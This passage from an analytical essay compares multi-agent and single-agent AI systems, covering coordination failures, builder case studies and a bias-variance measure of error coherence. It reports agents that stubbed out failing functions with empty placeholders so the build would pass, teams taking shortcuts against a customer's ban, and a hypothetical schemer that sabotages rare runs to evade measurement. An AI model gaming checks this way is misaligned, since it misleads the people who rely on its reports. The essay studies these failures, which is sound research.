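In these failures, the agents did not use a channel that was open to them. Each agent could have pasted its whole feature description into its first message, and both would then have known what the single agent knew. The loss of information was therefore avoidable here, even with two agents. Separate copies of the code did limit the agents, because neither could check the other's claims, but the experimenters chose that arrangement, and other teams can share a workspace.

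### When one agent does the team's work

In both experiments the single agent had more information than any member of the team. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report a theorem by Ao and colleagues (2026) that if two arrangements differ both in how agents coordinate and in what they can see, a researcher cannot tell from the difference in results which of the two matters. Ao and colleagues were concerned with teams that seem to win because they saw more, but the same caution applies to teams that lose because each member saw less. When Nechepurenko and Shuvalov held the model, tools and prompts fixed across five ways of coordinating, on 100 questions from a prediction market, no difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

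Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, had one agent carry out a team's whole workflow in a single conversation. At each step the software adds the next role's instructions to the end of it, and the agent plays that role with everything before it still in view. They prove that this gives the same results as separate agents if the agents all run on one model and see the same history, the tools behave predictably, and the program that chooses the next agent depends only on that history. Under those conditions the team divides only its instructions among its agents, so one would expect equal results.

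In the researchers' tests, mostly on the small model GPT-4o mini, the single agent scored close to the team. With workflows from AFlow, a program that designs them automatically, the single agent scored 91.1% against the team's 90.1% on one programming test, and 68.4 against 72.1 on questions that require combining facts. The team was two points ahead on each of two other tests. With the researchers' own, more compact workflows, the two never differed by more than a point. The single agent was usually cheaper because the model did not have to process the same text repeatedly, although the savings for GPT-4o mini are estimates. So one agent can usually replace the team on short tasks, but the hand-offs also did the team little harm.

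Tran and Kiela controlled a different resource, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model may generate while reasoning. Their questions require a chain of facts, for example finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
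|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequence of agents, each taking one step | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Agents working on separate parts at once | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Agents with different roles, all given the whole question | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Two agents debating | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Several independent answers and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens several teams beat the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this because no system produces useful reasoning in so little space. From 1,000 tokens up, the single agent leads on average, though not in every case. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, for example, debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and the single agent 41.9%. In the last column, the teams in which every member tackles the whole question have almost caught up, while the two that split it into parts remain about three to four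 points behind. The information argument predicts this pattern, though the gap is small.

At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 61% of the harder questions both as a single agent and as a sequence of agents. In 23 cases the sequence reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave a different one, and the single agent did the same in 9.

### When the single agent cannot use what it has

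The inequality compares the best possible performance given *C* with the best possible given *M*, but a real model may use *C* badly. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that if a long or noisy history leaves a single agent with only a degraded version of the context, the theorem no longer shows that it will do at least as well as a team whose members each read a part carefully and pass on a good summary. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of working out an answer. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a message that names them adds no information, but it spares the reader the work of finding them.

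They tested the idea by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequence of agents, but at 70% the sequence was clearly better. Masking the tokens had a similar effect. When they instead added sentences that were on topic but irrelevant, the single agent did better at every level. Long working histories probably resemble the added sentences more than random tokens, so the experiment shows that a team can outperform a single agent, but not that it usually will.

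A single agent also does worse as the amount of data grows. In *Silo-Bench*, an agent that received everything solved 97% of the easiest tasks when given the data of a two-agent team, but 20% when given the data of a hundred-agent team. The teams' scores fell from 82% to 10% over the same range, so dividing the data did not help here. But neither result shows how a team would do on material too large for any one agent to hold, where there could be no fully informed agent to compare it with.

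### Going back to the source

The losses in the chain calculation compound only because each agent relies entirely on the message before it. Suppose instead that every agent also rereads the customer's request and notices the ban on word lists half the time. If the sender knew about the ban with probability *s*, the receiver knows about it with probability 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.95*s*), which never falls below 0.95, however long the chain. An agent can also copy a sentence into its message word for word, which loses nothing. The information argument therefore applies most strongly to details that are too numerous to copy. An overall goal is often short enough to repeat at every hand-off, so a team might get the details of each job wrong and still keep track of its purpose.

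MAS-FIRE, as Meiklejohn reports it, offers some support. It found that teams working in a straight line were very fragile, while teams that looped back over their work withstood 79% to 91% of the inserted faults. A shared pool of messages that any agent could consult gave an advantage of about 25% when an agent's memory failed.

Agents may not use the source even when they have access to it, as ChatDev's fixed word list showed. In *Silo-Bench*, no model did best with shared files. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 32% of runs with shared files and 40% with broadcasts.

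### Single models lose track too

If hand-offs between agents caused most of the failures, a single model in one conversation should avoid them. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. For instance, a problem about making snowballs became a vague question about how long the job would take, and later turns supplied the production rate, the target, and the melting rate.

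The models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction in one message and 65% when the same information arrived over several turns. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%, more than these two figures imply, so the size of the drop depends on how one averages. Over several turns, the models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, offered a complete solution too early, and then relied on it after new information had contradicted it. The experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not show how large the drop is in their successors.

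These mistakes resemble the premature submissions in *Silo-Bench* and the wrong framings that persist in debates, yet no second agent was involved. The data-processing inequality also applies within a single agent. Once the software has shortened an agent's history, its later steps depend on a summary of the earlier ones, just as a coder depends on a planner's message. Dividing the work can even remove this kind of loss. An orchestrator that collects all the requirements first and then briefs a fresh agent in one message gives that agent the conditions under which Laban and Hayashi's models scored 90%.

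## The case that the failures are a stage of immaturity

Many engineers who build multi-agent systems agree that these systems often fail today, but think the failures are temporary. They think that current models are bad at briefing one another, that developers are only starting to learn how to organize them, and that both problems can be fixed.

### The exchange of June 2025

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Cognition co-founder Walden Yan advised developers to avoid multi-agent systems for the time being. He imagined a team of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent is asked for a moving background with green pipes and makes one that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third has to combine the two.

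Yan argued that copying the full request to every subagent would help only a little. A real request usually emerges over a long conversation, and by then the agent that divides the work has often read files and made choices of its own. Even if the subagents could see all of that, they couldn't see each other's work, so the bird and the background might still come out in different styles. Yan's principle was that "actions carry implicit decisions". The data-processing inequality doesn't cover this problem, because nobody had chosen a style when the work was divided, so no message could have passed it on.

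Yan recommended a single agent, with a second model to compress its history on very long jobs. But he thought the difficulty of passing context between agents was temporary, and he expected the ability to do so to "come for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people.

A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a team that worked. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search the web at the same time, and combines their findings. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched for one thing after another and failed.

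The team also used far more computing. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many. Anthropic attributes most of the gain to this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show that a team beats a single agent using the same number of tokens, and Tran and Kiela found that teams mostly lose their advantage when token use is equal.

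The early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and their agents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without further detail, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers dealt with much of this by rewriting the prompts. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits, and it has rules for how many agents to use for a question. Subagents can also save results to files and send the lead agent a reference, which avoids a second round of summarising.

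The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic's subagents gather information, whereas the agents in Yan's example each build part of a product. Anthropic also thought most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents, because coding has fewer parts that can be done independently than research does and agents were "not yet great" at coordinating in real time.

### What changed in ten months

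By April 2026 Cognition was using multi-agent systems itself, though only of a narrow kind. Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that these systems work best when one agent does the writing and the others review, advise or plan. In one arrangement, a reviewing agent checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

The reviewer does best when it starts without the coder's history, which seems to conflict with Yan's earlier advice to share full traces. He explains that models make worse decisions as their context fills up with commands, files and abandoned ideas. A fresh reviewer avoids that clutter and can question an instruction that the coder took for granted. The coder, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which objections to accept. So dividing the work can help when models use long histories badly, which is the exception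 Tran and Kiela allowed for.

Other arrangements were harder to get right. Cognition let its small, fast model SWE-1.5 consult a stronger one, but the small model often failed to identify when it needed help or what to ask. Consultation worked well between two frontier models. When one Devin managed others, it gave overly detailed instructions about code it had little context on, and it wrote them as if the other agents shared its context. Those agents didn't pass on messages meant for the rest of the team. Each problem required dedicated work, and Cognition is still working on all of them.

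Yan's forecast was therefore only partly right. He says that newer models are better at judging their own limits and what a collaborator needs to know, but cooperation between agents did not follow automatically. He still considers unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate freely, "mostly a distraction".

Anthropic has since found that a long job can need to be divided even when only one agent is working on it. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context filled, a problem it calls "context anxiety". Summarising the history was not enough to fix this, so the engineers replaced the agent at intervals with a fresh one that worked from a written handover. This used more tokens and made the system more complicated. It also turned a single agent into a chain of agents, with the hand-offs that a single agent is supposed to avoid.

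### The large runs of 2026

Some builders have gone well beyond Yan's advice and set dozens or hundreds of agents to write one program. Cursor, which makes a code editor, began with agents of equal rank. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Lin, describes how each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

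A hierarchy worked better. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. With this structure, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

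People chose the goal and spent a lot of time adjusting the prompts, which Lin says mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made most of the changes during the run. The result was only a proof of concept, and Lin later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

Anthropic's compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, had a simpler organisation, which Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen agents worked without an orchestrator, and each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. This worked while there were many separate tests to fix, but when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having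 GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files and leaving a random selection to the new one, so that the agents hit different bugs. He put most of his effort into the tests and largely left the agents alone. After nearly 2,000 sessions, costing almost $20,000, they had a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux with some help from GCC.

A person was much more closely involved in converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.

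About two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with each other's work because they shared one copy of the code. One agent ran a command that set aside all unfinished changes, another ran one that restored them, and a third command discarded them. Sumner banned such commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.

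Later, when Sumner asked the agents to make the whole program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. A preference for finishing the job as soon as possible could explain both this and the fixed word list in ChatDev's game. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. The finished program passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks on each of the main platforms. The run would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the same work.

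The rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent set a storage limit to a temporary value and left a comment saying a later phase would supply the right one. No later phase did, and real projects hit the limit. This kind of information loss can get past two reviewers and a million checks because the note is there to read but nobody acts on it.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. But Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found convincing signs that it was running the Rust version.

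### One task, two swarms

We can't tell from these accounts whether better organisation or better models produced the improvements, because the builders usually changed both. Cursor's next experiment, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, comes closer to separating the two. An old and a new version of the swarm each had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust, with the same models and the same amount of time. The agents received the 835-page manual but not the source code, the tests or internet access, and they did not know which test suite Cursor would use to grade them.

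In the old swarm, planners that were unaware of each other built the same component twice, and planners that knew about each other kept undoing each other's changes. Workers editing the same file tended to overwrite another worker's changes or abandon their own.

In the new version, planners make the design decisions themselves and must not leave the same question to two branches of the work. They record decisions in shared documents, which the code refers to, and a neutral agent resolves conflicting edits. Any agent may change central code if it leaves a comment explaining why. The change causes errors wherever other code depends on the old design, and the agents that run into those errors can read the explanation.

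The clearest comparison comes from the runs in which one model, Grok 4.5, did all the work:

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models used, and the old one scored between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm eventually passed the whole test. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, the old swarm also passed in the end, but it needed 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

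This supports the immaturity view, since duplicated work and collisions became much rarer with no change of model. Lin also argues that dividing the work helps in itself, because a single agent on a long job has to remember both the overall goal and the details of each step, whereas planners never fill their context with code and workers never need the whole plan.

But the experiment doesn't show that a team does better than one agent. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, so Lin draws no conclusions about their quality. The team did cost less. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives $5,153 for Opus 4.8 alone, against $1,339 when it planned the work and cheaper models carried it out. Newer models don't always make coordination easier. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it took wording more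 literally than the other models and went into runaway spirals, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead.

### Training agents to work in teams

Yan thinks some of the remaining failures come from training. Developers have rarely trained models in situations where an agent has to send its manager a message for the rest of the team, so agents don't do it by default. He says managers also give overly detailed orders because they learned in training to delegate only small tasks. Lin says agents avoid changing central code because they learned that habit from working alongside people on existing programs.

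If the agents fail because they lack certain skills, developers could train those skills. They already use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In a team, it is hard to decide which agents to reward because it is hard to tell which one caused a failure.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, avoided part of this problem when it trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct a swarm. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a method in which only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents stay as they are. The reward has three parts:

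R = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first part, r_perf, scores the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. That alone would encourage it to start subagents for no reason, so the third, r_finish, rewards it when the subagents complete their assigned tasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

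Moonshot also limits the team's time, which it measures in steps along the slowest path. At each stage it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, so dividing a task saves time only if it shortens the longest part. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 30 steps plus the orchestrator's own, whereas one agent doing the same work in sequence would need 52.

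This trains the orchestrator to divide work and to use what comes back. It does less for the failures Yan describes among subagents, since they don't learn and the reward doesn't directly encourage them to report discoveries that would help each other. The SQLite runs don't test the method either. According to The Decoder, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, but in those runs Composer only worked under other planners.

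### Builders' own successes

The large runs are a selected sample. Cursor sells tools for running agents, Anthropic sells the models, and neither says how many comparable projects it abandoned. A few completed projects can show that success is possible, but they can't provide a failure rate to compare with those in MAST. The builders' descriptions of what went wrong are more credible than their headline results, because they had less reason to exaggerate their problems.

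Yan, who builds such systems himself, also objects that the browser and the compiler had "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. The same is true of Bun, where the agents could compare each new file with the original and run an existing test suite. The SQLite swarm couldn't see its test, but it had a complete manual, and its models had probably been trained on SQLite's public source code. In all four cases, people had already decided what the finished program should do.

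By contrast, The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. These figures predate the 2026 runs, and companies may limit their agents out of caution as well as because the agents fail.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, with no existing answer to check against. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the rejections don't show that coordination was at fault, since a single agent might have made the same misjudgements. Still, they suggest that progress on collisions and duplicated work may not carry over to tasks where agents must decide for themselves what a good result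 would be.

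## The case that failure counts do not measure coherence

The two views described so far disagree about whether the failure rate will stay high, but neither outcome would settle how coherent a composite is. A failure rate measures how often a system fails at its task, not whether its failures resemble one another. A system that fails in the same way every time behaves more consistently than one that fails differently on each attempt.

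The objection applies to both views. Teams of agents that keep failing most of the time might still be working consistently toward one goal that differs from the customer's. If the failure rate falls, the remaining failures could all be of one kind, so the system would be more reliable but also more consistent in how it fails.

### Splitting the error in two

Statisticians divide error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its individual results around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the division to AI models by giving a model the same task many times:

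Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The measure is the sum of the variances over a set of tasks, divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely random.

Suppose two teams each build the word game many times. Each run produces the right program, a program with a fixed list, a program that crashes, or a program whose word never changes. Both teams produce the right program in 40% of runs. The steady team produces a program with a fixed list in the other 60%, while the scattered team produces each of the three failures in 20%.

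Each run can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The right outcome is (1, 0, 0, 0), so a successful run has a squared error of 0 and a failed run has a squared error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Both teams fail 60% of the time, so both have an average error of 1.2. The steady team's average result is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The scattered team's average result is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The rest of each team's average error is variance.

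| | Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady team | 40% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Scattered team | 40% | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A customer who ran the scattered team a hundred times and kept the most common outcome would almost always get the right program. Doing the same with the steady team would almost always produce the fixed list.

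The steady team never varies in how it fails, yet it scores 0.40, because switching between success and failure also counts as variance. If a system has only one way of failing and does so in a share *q* of its runs, its error is 2*q* and its squared bias is 2*q*², so its error-incoherence is 1 − *q*. The less often it fails, the more incoherent it appears:

| Failure rate | Always the same failure | Three failures, equally often |
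|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

At a failure rate of 10%, the measure barely distinguishes a system with one fixed fault from one with three. Comparisons are therefore most informative between systems that fail about equally often.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software from the SWE-bench test, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples before each question, so the variance includes sensitivity to irrelevant context.

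Frontier models could express doubt on multiple-choice questions by giving a probability for each option instead of choosing one. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the decomposition based on the distance between probability distributions, but squared error gave similar patterns. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which of each task's tests the model's code passed. Because a test can only pass or fail, the measure shows whether the same tests fail from run to run, but not whether they fail in the same way.

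Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where the researchers could measure it. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much weaker than the effect of reasoning length.

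Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

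Ensembling, or averaging several answers to one question, lowered the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. The researchers showed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. They note that ensembling is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually cannot undo an action and try again.

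They also report an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the team. He argued that the fear of a machine turning the planet into paperclip factories assumes that a very intelligent system would also be "supercoherent". Four people listed 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

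The survey recorded people's impressions of how well a single fixed goal explained each entity's behaviour, which is close to goal coherence but quite different from variation between repeated answers. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested that people see intelligent things act in a wider range of environments and mistake the resulting variety for a lack of coherence. On this account, an amoeba may look coherent because people see it act in few environments.

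The institutions in the survey are the only composite agents in the study. Every model in the experiments worked alone, including on the software repair tasks, where one agent ran in a simple loop with access to a command line.

### Whether variance says anything about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their critics mostly accept that errors became more scattered as models reasoned longer, but dispute what this implies.

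In February 2026, a user called RobertM published *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He objected that measuring incoherence as a ratio ignores the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, and this would not show that it could not pursue a harmful goal. He also objected that the small models in the imitation experiment missed their target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their failures do not indicate what a capable system would aim for.

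Two members of the research team replied in the discussion of RobertM's post. One conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. This researcher added that the study had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. The other defended the paper, arguing that the division of error into bias and variance is worth measuring because laboratories work hard to reduce total error but do not try to influence how the remainder divides. This second researcher also argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance would be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one run to the next, but made an exception for goals that training had instilled by rewarding the wrong thing. The team also revised its summary, which now calls the relationship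 between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

The measure handles deceptive models poorly. RobertM complained that the paper leaves out a model that hides a goal and behaves well during testing. The researcher answered that such a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. By the formula above, the schemer would show up as bias only if it failed the task in most runs. An agent that sabotages one run in a hundred, always in the same way, scores 0.99. A researcher who knew what triggered the sabotage and looked only at those runs would give the same agent a score of 0.

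Variation can also serve a goal. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player would look incoherent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who wants to avoid losing should be unpredictable. The score also depends on how the researcher sorts the outcomes. Suppose the scattered team's three failures are all short cuts, each the quickest way to finish on that occasion. Counting them as one kind of failure lowers the team's error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.40, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

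A different commenter considered the main finding trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But a mistake can be consistent. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, the measure counts the mistake mostly as bias. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a stronger objection. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. This effect would depend on the questions, and it would produce the same pattern when longer and shorter answers are compared, even if the models had no particular tendency to lose track of their reasoning.

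The best defence of the measure's relevance to goals came from a commenter who distinguished two ways AI might develop. In one, a system becomes good at achieving almost anything before people have given it the right aim. Its failures should then be consistent, because a skilled system with the wrong aim would keep choosing the best way to achieve it. In the other, the system does not become that skilled before it has the right aim, and there is no reason to expect its errors to agree. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against the first possibility, which is the more dangerous one. The commenter called a well-calibrated version of the claim "extremely weak evidence". That seems about right for models tested alone on questions with known answers, and the evidence is weaker still for composites.

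High error-incoherence can also have several causes. In *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong user distinguishes agents that lose track of information they had, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that understand the situation and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the user proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both steps would point to the agent's values. The first step matches the test for a lost instruction in the word game. The user expects lost information to account for most of the scatter in long runs, but reports no experiment.

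### Groups that hold together around a mistake

The catalogues of failures mix cases where a group falls apart with cases where it holds together too well, such as premature consensus and persistent wrong framing. Pitre and colleagues found that in failed debates where agents had agreed too soon, the agents later ignored tool results 2.8 times as often as in debates that had reached the same round without such an agreement, and ignored corrections 1.6 times as often. These are correlations, but they fit a group that has settled on an answer and protects it.

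A group oscillates when it keeps changing its majority answer, which is inconsistency in the ordinary sense. Pitre and colleagues compared otherwise similar groups on the same questions and found that putting a supervisor in charge reduced oscillation but did not reduce failures overall. A failure count would not show that the groups had become steadier.

The agents' shared origins probably contribute. In the same study, teams built from one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from errors. Pitre and colleagues suggest that such agents coordinate easily but have the same blind spots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two related dangers for organisations that control all their own agents: monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models can all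 fail on the same input, and conformity bias, in which agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Averaging the agents' answers cannot remove a blind spot they all share, because averaging reduces only variance.

A system can be coherent within one run without failing the same way across runs. Debating agents might defend one wrong answer for five rounds today and a different one tomorrow. Their error-incoherence would be high even though each debate was orderly. ChatDev repeated finished steps in almost every run on one model, a consistent failure that looks disorderly in a single trace. Labels on individual traces describe what happened within a run, and MAST's shares pool many tasks and systems, so they cannot show whether a team would repeat its failure if given the same task again.

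### Failing competently

Whether a failure repeats is also a separate matter from whether the system could have succeeded. A system fails incompetently when it lacks the skill or information to do what people asked. It fails competently when it had both and effectively did something else. The word game could go wrong in any of four ways:

| | Same failure in every run | Different failures in different runs |
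|---|---|---|
| **Incompetent** | The planner always leaves out the ban on fixed lists, so the reviewer always approves one | The team loses a different requirement each time |
| **Competent** | The team could connect an outside source of words but always uses a list because that finishes the job sooner | The team could do the work but takes whichever short cut is quickest that day |

Error-incoherence separates the columns, while fears about misaligned goals concern the bottom row, competent failure. Telling competent failure from a lack of skill requires checking whether the same system succeeds when its shortcut no longer works. The Bun rewrite comes close to this test, because the agents stopped using empty stand-ins once reviewers began to reject them. The agents evidently could do better, so the stand-ins look more like competent failure than a lack of skill. However, stricter reviewing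 may also have given the agents new information by making clear what counted as finished.

Reid and colleagues concentrate on failures from limited ability. They judge that most current risks to organisations come from unreliable agents, and fewer from agents capable of strategic deception, though they advise organisations to follow research on deception as models improve. Catalogues compiled for such organisations will mostly contain failures from limited ability. The proportion of these failures reflects what users encountered in the systems of that period, and it may change as models become more capable.

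A team can also fail when every member is competent. Reid and colleagues' six failure modes include mixed motives, in which each agent sensibly pursues its own objective but the combined result is worse for the organisation. Drexler had raised the same possibility for collections of services. The team as a whole would then look incompetent, even though each member would look like a capable goal-seeker if examined alone.

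### Repeating one team's run

The procedure that Hägele and colleagues used on single models could be extended to teams of agents. Researchers would choose a team and a single-agent baseline with the same model, tools and token budget, and run both at least 30 times on each task. They would define the outcome categories in advance, so that nobody could later choose categories that made the failures look alike or different. Then they would split each system's error into bias and variance. CooperBench's tasks would be suitable because each has tests for two features, and a single agent can do both.

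Because error-incoherence depends on how often a system fails, the researchers should also compare failed runs alone. One simple measure is the chance that two failed runs picked at random failed in the same way. This chance is 100% for the steady team in the example and 33% for the scattered one, and neither figure would change if both teams failed half as often.

The comparison could come out either way. Single models' errors became more scattered in longer runs, and a team takes more steps than one agent. The scatter should grow further if hand-offs drop a different detail each time. But when several agents answer the same question and combine their answers, they act partly as an ensemble, which reduces scatter. Agents that persuade one another may instead amplify whatever error the first speaker made, so that they agree within each debate but reach different answers when the debate is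 repeated. An assembly line like MetaGPT's and a debating group might therefore shift scatter in opposite directions from the same baseline.

Cost would restrict the experiment to fairly short jobs. Thirty repetitions of Anthropic's compiler project would cost about $600,000, not counting baseline runs. Short jobs also give a team the least time to drift from its goal.

To learn whether a consistent failure reflects a goal, the researchers would also have to run the team on other jobs, such as the chess program and the tax calculator. If the team takes shortcuts there too, and does the work properly when a reviewer blocks the shortcuts, a preference for finishing early becomes a much better explanation than a poor way of handling requests about word games.

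## Whether better organisation or better models remove the failures

The builders of the large runs of 2026 usually changed their models and their methods together. A cleaner test changes only one. Failures that come from how a team divides its work should disappear when the team is reorganised with the same model, while failures that come from the model should disappear when a stronger one is put into the same team. Researchers have run both kinds of test, and the results differ from one failure to the next.

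### Repairs to two systems

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev while keeping GPT-4o as its model. They used 32 tasks, ranging from a body-mass calculator to a two-player chess game, and the original ChatDev completed 8.

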